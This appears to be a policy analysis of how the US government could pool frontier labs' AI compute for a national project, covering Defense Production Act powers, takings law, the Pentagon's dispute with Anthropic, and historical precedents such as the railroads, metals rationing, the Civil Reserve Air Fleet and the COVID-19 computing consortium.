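*Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes SpaceX as renting out unused capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) says SpaceX had no surplus and could not make Colossus 1 work for its own models. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once. Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two, its network was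 aging, and its chips came from several generations. By Ludlow's account, these problems kept SpaceX from fully using the site, so the first two articles are each partly right.

Training one model across Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus 2 could have wasted a lot of compute just because their chips run at different speeds. At the end of 2025, the two had 340,000 chips between them, equivalent to about 554,000 H100s. If each chip got an equal share of a training job and had to wait for the slowest, every chip would work at the speed of an H100. The combined cluster would then deliver the equivalent of 340,000 H100s, a loss of 39%. Engineers can recover some of that by giving the faster chips more work, but they then have to keep chips with unequal workloads synchronized.

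Merging rival labs' machines into one cluster would be difficult. SpaceX owned all three campuses and used mostly Nvidia chips, yet still had trouble combining the sites across about ten miles. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, so distance doesn't make this impossible, but Google designed its chips and networks together. Running separate jobs at each site would be far easier for a joint project.

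Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 to serve Claude's subscribers, which is easier than training a frontier model. Each copy of the model needs only a small group of chips, so an older network and a mix of chip types matter much less. Anthropic's experience is good evidence that a competitor can take over a cluster within weeks for inference, but weaker evidence that it could do so for a frontier training run.

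### What stayed with SpaceX

Anthropic got the use of ordinary processors, storage and networking as well as the AI chips, according to the prospectus passage quoted in *SpaceX*, an investment newsletter by robonomics. SpaceX continued to own and operate the sites, so its staff still control the power, the data halls and the hardware. It also kept its Grok models and most of its newest cluster. The newsletter estimated in June that Anthropic and Google were renting about 205,000 of the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, which left 345,000 for SpaceX's own work and other customers. Later deals have probably reduced that number.

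SpaceX can also take the machines back by giving the notice its contract requires. Ludlow reported that Musk had warned SpaceX might need them itself if compute became very scarce. In June SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed" to other customers or to its own models.

SpaceX had a reason to make this sound simple because, as Cape Fear Advisors explain, it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic enough to have to file the contracts publicly. Its claim about other customers is believable, since Nvidia chips were scarce and many developers could use them, but its claim about its own models is less convincing for Colossus 1, where its teams had already run into trouble.

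Colossus was close to an ideal case for a handover. One company controlled the site and operated the machines, the chips were a type Anthropic already used, and the previous user had mostly left. At a site like Abilene, a project would have to coordinate with Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, and OpenAI would first have to move its work elsewhere.

### How much could labs redirect without cutting off customers?

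A lab that wants to keep its services running can lend only the compute it uses for research and training. Serving users accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Downing. DeepMind's research used perhaps 1 million H100 equivalents.

Labs also need some of their research compute to fix and test the models that customers are using, and to cover breakdowns and surges in demand. The last column below assumes that each lab keeps back a fifth of its research compute for these purposes.

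| Lab | Total at end of 2025 (million H100e) | Serving customers | Research and training | Could be redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Three labs | 4.52 | 1.85 | 2.66 | 2.13 |

On these assumptions, the three labs could redirect about 47% of their compute. If they kept two-fifths of their research compute, they could redirect 1.6 million H100e, or 35%. The Anthropic row applies a share of 2026 spending to machines from 2025, and some of its machines cost much more per hour than others. If only half of Anthropic's compute went to research, the three labs' research total would fall to about 2.5 million H100e. No similar breakdown exists for Meta's or SpaceX's lab.

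The redirectable share of compute may be shrinking. OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to research in 2025 than in 2024, so serving users took a larger share. If serving reached two-thirds, OpenAI could redirect only about 27% of its compute, compared with 40% in the table.

A project could also borrow serving machines when demand is low, if its jobs could stop at short notice. If a third of the machines were idle for eight hours a day, borrowing them would add the equivalent of 0.2 million H100e running around the clock. Labs probably already use much of this idle time for their own research, so the table may include some of it.

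The compute that is easiest to hand over may already be serving customers. Almost any lab could use the Nvidia chips in Colossus 1, but Anthropic rented it to serve subscribers. To release it without cutting them off, Anthropic would have to move them to machines it now uses for research, many of which use Trainium chips or TPUs. Claude already runs on both, so Anthropic could do this, but its research would slow. Giving the Trainium machines to OpenAI's researchers instead would be harder, because they would first have to adapt their software.

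## What could the US government compel, and what would it owe?

The federal government could probably order a cloud company to serve a national project ahead of a lab, at the usual price, but it has almost no existing power to take ownership of the chips. A lab that lost access to machines because of such an order might get no compensation, depending largely on whether it had leased particular racks or bought a service.

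### Is the Defense Production Act in force?

The DPA's compulsory powers are in force until December 11, 2026. Congress has always given them an expiry date. It last extended them through a single clause in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). The law passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026), though those votes were mainly about keeping the government open.

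Congress sometimes misses these deadlines. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, including one in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new rated contracts. The law firm Haynes Boone says they could arguably still place rated orders under some existing contracts.

Some provisions of the Act have no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They include section 707, which protects companies from being sued for obeying an order, and the antitrust defense in section 708.

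A longer renewal of the Defense Production Act might bring tighter limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. The limit would be fairly weak, because a president can declare a national emergency without Congress, and dozens of such declarations are already in effect.

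### How a rated order would work

Section 101 of the DPA contains two powers, priority and allocation. Under the priority power, a supplier must fill a rated order ahead of its other customers' orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out. A national AI project could use it as follows:

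1. The defense, energy or homeland security secretary determines that the project is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. This would be easy for a military project and harder for one that mainly builds commercial models.

2. An agency signs a rated contract, either with a cloud company or with the lab that runs the project. There are two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders come first.

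3. The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order.

4. The rating passes down the supply chain. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI a rated contract to build a model, OpenAI would have to place rated orders for the compute it needed. Oracle would then have to put those orders ahead of its unrated customers, and could need to place rated orders with Nvidia for more chips.

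5. The supplier delays other work as far as necessary. It generally chooses which customers have to wait, unless the government also tells it whose capacity to use.

The government has to pay for what it orders. Section 707 bars suppliers from charging more for rated orders than for comparable ones, but it doesn't entitle the government to a discount. A million H100e would cost about $12 billion a year at $1.34 per H100e-hour, the price used earlier for Meta's rental deals, and about $39 billion a year at the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX.

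Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a service the supplier doesn't perform. A supplier can also refuse if it makes the item or provides the service only for its own use and has filled no outside orders for it in the past two years.

The own-use exception could matter a great deal for labs with wealthy parent companies. Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025, so it could argue that it need not accept rated orders for its chips. If Meta began renting out capacity, it would have to accept rated orders up to roughly the amount it had sold. Google and SpaceX already rent out large fleets, but they could try the same argument for the chips they reserve for their own labs. The Commerce Department can override these exceptions, so they would probably only delay a determined government.

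A company that willfully disobeys a DPA order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its executives risk up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, expects a company in this position to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order.

### Allocation and the civilian market

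The allocation power goes further. The president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Commerce Department rules provide for three kinds of allocation order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. Google might have to keep a third of its TPUs available, for example.

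- A directive tells a company to do something or to stop doing it. The department could tell Oracle to move a particular cluster to the project.

- An allotment limits how much of a resource a company may use for a given purpose, which could restrict a lab's training runs.

Under the same rules, the department is supposed to use allocation only if priority orders would not meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It should also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. An order that took nearly all of one lab's compute and none of its competitors' would be hard to reconcile with that policy.

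To control the civilian market as a whole, the president must also find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The statute requires this finding only for controlling a material's "general distribution" in the marketplace, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition for using any of the section's powers. A plan to ration AI chips among every lab and cloud company would therefore almost certainly need the finding, while one order to Amazon would not.

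Future law might limit how long such a plan could last. In June 2026, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A project could complete several training runs in those 18 months, but it could hardly plan around five-year chip leases.

Officials would first need to know who had which machines. A different part of the DPA lets the government demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. Demanding the labs' compute contracts would go modestly further, and officials would learn from them which suppliers to approach.

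### Could the government seize the data centers?

Title II of the original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property in return for compensation. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Priority and allocation orders can redirect a company's output and facilities, but they do not transfer ownership.

The main surviving seizure power is in a law on military conscription, 50 U.S.C. 3816. It lets the president order articles or materials from a factory, mine or other facility if Congress has authorized the government to buy them exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses, fails to deliver on time or won't accept a fair price, the government can seize and run the facility, but it must pay fair compensation.

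This power is a poor fit for a joint AI project. Computing time is a service, so a court might not treat it as an article or material. The government could order a finished model instead, but it would still have to show that the purchase was exclusively for military or nuclear use. A company that filled the order would also keep its data center.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is a precedent against a president seizing data centers without clear authority. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so. Title II of the Defense Production Act and the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed some seizures, but Truman had not used their procedures.

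Justice Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. A president who seized data centers today would have a harder case than Truman in one respect, because Congress has since let the DPA's requisition power lapse. Congress could authorize such a seizure by passing a new law like the one President Wilson used to take over the railroads in 1917.

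Seizure might also be less useful than a rated order, especially for chips like Trainium that need Amazon's support. A rated order for computing would require Amazon to keep providing a working service and the staff to run it.

### An order that displaces Anthropic

Suppose the Commerce Department ordered Amazon to give a national project half the capacity it owes Anthropic, for one year. At the average minimum payment in Anthropic's contract, that capacity would be worth $5.5 billion.

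Amazon would lose little, because the project would pay it about as much as Anthropic does. Anthropic would struggle to sue Amazon for breaking their contract, because Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company from damages and penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

The best-known test of this shield is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). Eastern sued the aircraft maker for delivering jets late during the Vietnam War, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million. McDonnell Douglas argued that it had put military work first at the government's request, often after informal pressure. A federal appeals court overturned the award and held that the shield covered informal demands as well as formal orders. Amazon might therefore have a defense even if officials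 had made their demand only by phone, but it would still have to show that the demand caused the shortage.

This could give a cloud company an excuse to favor its own AI team. If the order did not specify whose machines to use, Amazon could take them all from Anthropic. Amazon's large stake in Anthropic makes that unlikely, but SpaceX has no similar reason to protect Anthropic.

Anthropic would presumably stop paying for the missing capacity, which would save it $5.5 billion. If its revenue fell in proportion to its compute, as in the earlier estimate for losing all of Amazon's machines, it would lose about $11.4 billion in sales and be roughly $5.9 billion worse off, not counting customers who never came back.

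Section 707 would not make the government cover this loss. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of the herbicide Agent Orange asked the government to reimburse what they had paid to settle veterans' claims, arguing partly that the DPA had compelled them to produce the herbicide. The Supreme Court ruled against them. Anthropic would need a different basis for its claim, most likely the Fifth Amendment.

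### What would the displaced lab get?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Anthropic would have to show that the government had taken its property, since losing business because of a government order is not enough. In two cases arising from the First World War, the Supreme Court reached opposite results for companies in similar positions.

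In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from a mill below the market price. The government requisitioned the mill's entire steel plate production for 1918 and told the mill not to fill Omnia's order. The Court denied Omnia compensation because the government had taken the mill's steel but had only frustrated Omnia's contract, which the government neither wanted nor used.

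In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the paper company had leased the right to draw water for its mill from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls. The government requisitioned the power company's entire output and had the power company redirect the mill's water to its own generators, leaving the mill without that water for nearly ten months. The government argued that it had dealt only with the power company, but the Court ordered it to pay the paper company because the paper company had a property right in the water.

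In both cases the government gave its order to the supplier, and the customer lost its supply. The difference was that Omnia had only a promise of future steel, whereas International Paper already had a right to the water that the government redirected.

Anthropic's Amazon contract looks more like Omnia's, because Amazon has promised to provide computing and may be free to choose the machines. More recent law also favors the government. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress moved airport security screening to federal employees, and the screening company Huntleigh lost its contracts with airlines. A federal appeals court followed *Omnia* in 2008 and denied Huntleigh compensation.

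An equipment lease is closer to International Paper's position. Anthropic has a five-year right to use the particular racks it leases through AI XPV Platform. If the government ran a national project on them, it would be using the very equipment Anthropic had rented. An owner would have a stronger claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, just as when it takes land.

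| What the lab has | Example | Closest case | Claim to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cloud service | Anthropic's contract with Amazon | *Omnia* | Weak |
| A service that uses all of a named site | Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 | Between the two | Uncertain |
| A lease of particular racks | Anthropic's lease from AI XPV Platform | *International Paper* | Strong |
| Its own chips | Meta's Nvidia chips | *Horne* | Strongest |

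A court would look beyond the contract's label at what the lab could do with the machines, whether the supplier could substitute others, and whether state law treated the lab's interest as property. Anthropic's arrangement at Colossus 1 is hard to classify because SpaceX owns and operates the machines but has promised Anthropic the whole site.

OpenAI seems more exposed than Anthropic, because it probably buys most of its compute as a service. Anthropic is moving toward leasing for commercial reasons, but leasing would also improve its position if the government redirected its machines.

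What the government owed could also depend on how it wrote the order. If the project took over Anthropic's contract and bought computing at Anthropic's price, Anthropic could argue that the government had taken the contract. Ordering new capacity directly from Amazon would reduce that risk. Dealing only with Amazon would offer less protection for leased racks, since International Paper won its case even though the government had dealt only with its supplier.

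Even a winning claim might not cover the lab's full loss, because compensation normally equals the market value of the property, which excludes most lost profits. Suppose Anthropic had leased the capacity in the example for $5.5 billion a year, and the market rent had since risen by 50% to $8.25 billion. If Anthropic still owed rent to its lessor, the government would pay it $8.25 billion, which is $2.75 billion more than it owed. If it could not rent replacement capacity, it would lose about $11.4 billion in sales, for a net loss of about $8.6 billion. Its loss would be close to nothing if it could rent replacements at the market price.

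A tenant might also recover some moving costs. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government temporarily took over part of a warehouse that GM was leasing, and the Supreme Court held that the cost of moving out could count in setting a fair rent. But a lab would normally have to bring its claim in the Court of Federal Claims after the government had taken the machines, so it would have to pay its bills while it waited for compensation.

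### What lenders would get

If the government acquired the chips outright, lenders could rely on *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A boatbuilder in Maine had defaulted on a Navy contract, and the government took ownership of the unfinished hulls. The builder's unpaid suppliers had liens on the hulls for their materials, but they could not enforce liens against federal property. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens and owed the suppliers what the liens were worth.

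A lien can be worth less than the debt it secures. If the government took all the racks in the $63 billion SPV when they were worth $50 billion, the lenders could claim at most $50 billion. The second-lien lenders would bear the $13 billion loss, just as they would if the racks sold for $50 billion after a default.

A rated order would leave the lenders in a weaker legal position, though they might be better off financially. Their liens would survive, so they would have no claim under *Armstrong*. They would still be paid as long as somebody kept paying the rent. Equipment leases often require the customer to keep paying no matter what happens to the equipment, so Anthropic might owe rent on racks that a national project was using. If Anthropic defaulted as a result, the government might argue that it owed the lenders nothing because it had frustrated their loan, as it had frustrated Omnia's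 contract.

Lenders would therefore want a guarantee before the project started. The DPA already has a loan guarantee program, but it lacks the money for a deal of this size. The Congressional Research Service reports that the DPA's fund can normally carry over no more than $750 million a year, far less than the $6.3 billion estimated earlier as the cost of guaranteeing the SPV's loans. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, but largely for purposes such as munitions, chemicals and minerals.

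### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the government came close to testing the Defense Production Act (DPA) on a frontier lab. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that he threatened to label Anthropic a security risk if it didn't agree, or to use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

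Rozenshtein thought the strength of a Defense Production Act order would depend on what it demanded. The government could argue that Claude without contractual restrictions was an existing product on new terms, while Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product. An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. An order for ordinary cloud computing would avoid most of this dispute, since Amazon already sells it.

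Anthropic refused, and the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

That ban could have cut off Anthropic's compute. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors, so under Hegseth's order they could not have sold Anthropic cloud services. Microsoft is a Pentagon contractor too. No single supplier could do this much damage, and the government would not have paid for any chips. But the freed machines would have gone back to the cloud companies, so a joint project would still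 have had to rent them.

The Pentagon relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of the military code, lets it keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems with few procedural protections for the supplier. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that section 3252 allows only three kinds of procurement decision, none of which covers contractors' private business. Congress passed a separate law when the government wanted broader restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei.

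In court, the government described the designation much more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department acknowledged that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under that interpretation, Amazon and Google could presumably also keep selling compute to Anthropic.

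The courts then split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the section 3252 designation and the contractor ban. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, and Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

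Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted that the designation would not survive. They were right about section 3252 and the contractor ban, which posed the greatest danger to Anthropic's compute. But the appeals court's decision suggests that some judges will defer to the government on military AI. When the same court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the government's interests against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court might reason similarly if a lab asked for an emergency ruling against a DPA order.

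### The June order to withdraw two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

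This power applies more directly to models than to compute. Withdrawing a model can free the machines that serve it, but Anthropic would still have the right to use them and owe its minimum payments. The government could use this financial pressure to get a lab to lend capacity to a project. If officials openly tied the models' return to such a deal, the lab could argue that they were misusing export controls.

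The June order is good evidence that the government can act against a frontier lab within days without using the DPA. But withdrawing a model for 19 days involves none of the work of moving a cluster to a new user, so the order is weak evidence that the government could run a national project.

### Could the DPA consolidate compute, as in *AI 2027*?

In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, the president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American labs. He then has most of their compute sold to the leading lab, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

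The pool's size is plausible, since the five frontier labs already used at least 38% of the compute running at the end of 2025. But the scenario combines three actions with very different legal support.

Giving the leading lab priority is the easiest to defend. If the lab had a rated contract for a defense project, it could go ahead of other customers at several cloud companies, as long as it ordered only what the contract required. Shutting down the other labs' projects would require the allocation power, which is much less tested. Forcing those labs to sell their chips has no clear basis in the DPA because Congress let Title II expire, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no chips to sell.

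Legal scholars disagree about how far allocation could go. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, Farber (2026) reads the DPA as a wartime law that allows "fairly heavy-handed economic control". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government, though he was discussing access to Claude, not pooling compute. The government used its allocation power to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

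James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military appeals court, is more skeptical. He found that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War. Some agencies believe the DPA lets them make companies accept orders for products they don't normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly in the law. His objection applies more to an order making Meta open its private data centers to a competitor than to an order for cloud computing, which suppliers already sell.

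The labs could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency uses an old law for something of vast economic importance. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Three justices, short of a majority, found no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national security laws, as Endrias and Rozenshtein note. The government could answer that Congress wrote the DPA specifically to let presidents direct industry.

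The DPA could probably give a national project priority on a large amount of rented compute for a limited time. The government probably could not use it to carry out the whole consolidation in *AI 2027* without a new law or the companies' agreement. A president might still get that agreement by threatening to use the DPA, because a company facing months of litigation may prefer to negotiate. Rozenshtein makes this point about the February dispute, when other labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. But a company can also refuse to settle, as Anthropic did when it chose to go to court.

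## How has privately owned capacity been pooled before?

The US government has pooled private companies' capacity several times, usually without buying it. In 1917 it took control of the railroads and paid the owners rent. During the Second World War it rationed metals and left the mills privately owned. Since 1951 it has had an arrangement to call up airliners in an emergency. In 2020 it helped organize a pool of donated supercomputer time for COVID-19 research.

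| Case | Legal basis | What owners received | Who ran the assets | Time to pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | Wartime powers in a 1916 law, then the Federal Control Act of 1918 | Rent based on three years' average income | A federal agency, mostly through the railroads' own staff | Two days to take control, months to clear the backlog | Freight moved again, but the government lost over $1 billion |
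| Controlled Materials Plan, 1942–1945 | Second War Powers Act of 1942 | Payment for metal sold, at controlled prices | The owners | Eight months | Orders matched the supply of metal |
| Civil Reserve Air Fleet, since 1951 | Contracts, under the DPA | Access to military business, and pay for flights | The airlines, on missions the military chose | 24 to 48 hours | Three activations |
| COVID-19 computing consortium, 2020 | A statement of intent | Nothing | The owners | About two weeks | Over 115 projects, with mixed effects on the pandemic |

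### Renting the railroads

The railroads first tried to pool their lines voluntarily. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, their executives formed a board to run the lines as one system. But a railroad that sent freight over a competitor's shorter route lost the revenue, and the law restricted revenue sharing between competitors. Government agencies also marked so many shipments as urgent that the label no longer showed which to move first. By winter, loaded cars were jamming the eastern ports and rail yards.

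President Wilson took control of the railroads on December 28, 1917. The companies kept their property and most of their staff stayed at work, but a federal director general could send freight by the quickest route, regardless of who owned the track. In March 1918 Congress set the rent the government would pay each railroad at its average yearly operating income for the three years to June 1917. Owners received this rent regardless of how much traffic their lines carried, so they no longer lost money by cooperating.

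The backlog cleared during 1918. The government lost money largely because wages and other costs rose faster than the rates it charged. It returned the lines after 26 months, and some disputes over their condition took years to settle.

Labs in a joint project would have a similar problem if the project paid only for the machines it used, because each lab would want the work run on its own cluster. A fixed payment to every member would help, but it would suit cloud companies better than labs. A lab that stopped competing could lose its lead in AI models, and rent for its machines would not make up for that.

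The 1918 formula would badly underpay the owners of AI chips. OpenAI's spending on compute averages about $24 billion a year over 2024 to 2026, less than half of what it expected to spend in 2026 alone. The $63 billion SPV that will lease chips to Anthropic has no past income. The 1918 law let the president agree on a different sum where the average would be unfair, but in AI almost every owner would need that exception.

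The railroads had a lot of secured debt too. Wilson let them keep paying interest to their bondholders out of the rent they received. Chip lenders might accept the same arrangement if the rent covered their loans.

The biggest difference is that chips become obsolete faster. A locomotive still had most of its working life left after 26 months of federal control, but 26 months is more than two-fifths of a five-year chip lease. If world compute kept tripling every year, a fleet that started with 10% of it would have less than 1% after 26 months, even if the government returned every chip in working order.

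### Rationing metal

Early in the Second World War, the government used priority ratings much like those on today's rated orders. By 1942 it had given high ratings to more orders than the mills could fill, so a high rating no longer guaranteed any metal. The War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, announced the Controlled Materials Plan that November and had it fully working by July 1943. The plan covered steel, copper and aluminum, and worked in quarterly rounds:

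1. The armed services and other agencies estimated how much metal their programs needed.

2. The board compared the requests with expected output and cut them until the total fit.

3. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, which passed portions on to their own suppliers.

4. Manufacturers ordered metal against their allotments, and the mills had to fill those orders first.

The plan solved the problem of promising the same metal twice, and the government revived it for the Korean War. Its contribution to war production is harder to judge because production was already rising steeply before the plan took effect.

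The government could ration new AI chips in a similar way. If chipmakers' cumulative compute sales tripled in 2026, they would sell another 40 million H100e that year, and 15% of those would match all the compute the five frontier labs used at the end of 2025. Rationing would be more effective because chips become obsolete quickly, so whoever controls the new ones soon controls most of the world's compute.

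Rationing new chips would also leave existing leases and liens unchanged. It would hurt companies that had borrowed to build data centers and then could not get chips for them. Anthropic would be at risk too, because it signs long leases on buildings before it orders the hardware. The project would still need its own buildings and power, so the government might have to ration those as well.

Two features of the metals plan would be hard to reproduce. First, steel plate from different mills was largely interchangeable, whereas a lab whose software runs on Nvidia chips cannot easily use TPUs. Second, the agencies requesting metal were all fighting the same war, though they still had reason to exaggerate their needs. Rival labs would have even more reason to, because the allocation of chips would determine which labs stayed at the frontier. Rationing the whole civilian market would also require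 the special presidential finding in the DPA.

### Paying airlines to stand by

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) dates from December 1951, after the Berlin airlift had shown how much the military might need civilian aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021) explains that CRAF operates under the allocation power of the Defense Production Act (DPA), although airlines join by signing contracts. In August 2021, the program had 24 airlines and 450 aircraft. To join its international part, an airline had to pledge 40% of its suitable aircraft and keep four crews for each one.

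Airlines join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet because the military reserves peacetime passenger and cargo business for members. In a call-up, airlines keep flying and maintaining their own aircraft while the military decides where they go, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. Each aircraft must be ready 24 to 48 hours after the military assigns it a mission. Air Mobility Command, which runs the military's side of the program, has promised to use each activated aircraft at least 12 hours a day, so that the planes airlines commit do not sit idle.

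The military has activated the fleet three times:

- From August 1990 to May 1991, for the Gulf War.

- From February to June 2003, for the invasion of Iraq.

- In August 2021, for the evacuation of Afghanistan. Six airlines provided 18 aircraft, which carried evacuees onward from bases outside the country while military aircraft flew in and out of Kabul.

The 2021 activation used 4% of the fleet, and the Pentagon expected no major effect on commercial flights. Four percent of the five labs' compute at the end of 2025 would be about 240,000 H100e, slightly less than all of Colossus 1.

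A standby contract for compute could copy several parts of this arrangement. The operator would keep running its machines, which would save most of the weeks it takes to hand a cluster to a new user. Officials could inspect the data centers and approve their security in advance, as they do with airlines. If every lab pledged the same percentage, a call-up would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

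The program also suggests a way to handle lenders. Airlines lease or borrow against many of their aircraft, and American aircraft leases and mortgages routinely allow the airline to pledge a plane to CRAF, so lenders know about the possibility before they set their terms. Chip leases could include a similar clause, but adding one to leases Anthropic has already signed would mean asking the lenders for consent.

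Government business would be a weaker incentive for cloud companies than it is for airlines. The Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract, shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, had a ceiling of $9 billion over several years. That is less than Anthropic owes Amazon alone in an average year. The government would probably have to pay a standby fee instead. At the price used earlier for Meta's rental deals, a 10% fee on a million H100e would cost $1.2 billion a year before anybody used the machines.

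Airlines can also accept the bargain because call-ups are rare and fairly short. A project to build AGI might need a lab's machines for years, and the lab would charge far more for that than for a small chance of losing them for a few months.

Even the airlines' cooperation may not last. The Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)* (2008) described the relationship between the airlines and the military as apparently good for both, but warned that their interests could diverge. According to Aviation Week's *USAF*, the Air Force's mobility chief more recently warned that manufacturers were building too few widebody aircraft for the military to rely on the fleet. A right to call on compute would likewise be less useful in a chip shortage, when a project would need it most.

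### Donating supercomputer time

Of the four cases, only the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium pooled computing. Brase, Campbell and colleagues, who helped organize it, recount its history in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2022). IBM began exploring the idea on March 11, 2020, and took it to the White House on March 17. The first research project started on March 26.

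The consortium could move this fast because its members accepted a short statement instead of signing formal legal agreements. Under it, they would provide computing free of charge, at their own risk and without liability to one another. The founders included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, NASA and the Department of Energy, whose laboratories ran the world's two most powerful supercomputers. Within months the consortium had 43 members, including Nvidia, AMD and institutions in Japan, South Korea and Europe.

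Members kept control of their machines. One committee judged the scientific merit of each proposal. Another, made up of members' representatives, matched approved projects with suitable computers. Researchers then signed up with the machine's owner, which usually took a day or two.

The consortium's members offered access to more than 600 petaflops of computing and over 50,000 GPUs, the type of chip now used for AI. About 9,000 H100s would provide the same 600 petaflops by the 64-bit measure common for supercomputers, and Colossus 1 alone has some 200,000 chips of that generation. The consortium had no common system for tracking use, so researchers may have used much less than the capacity offered.

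The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium supported over 115 projects. A University of Tennessee team identified three existing drugs that worked against live virus in the laboratory. A Duke University team used Microsoft's cloud to model how patients could share a ventilator, and applied for emergency approval. But Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects closest to patient care did worst, partly because researchers lacked patient data and connections to hospitals. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020) similarly argued that good data was an even more basic need than computing power.

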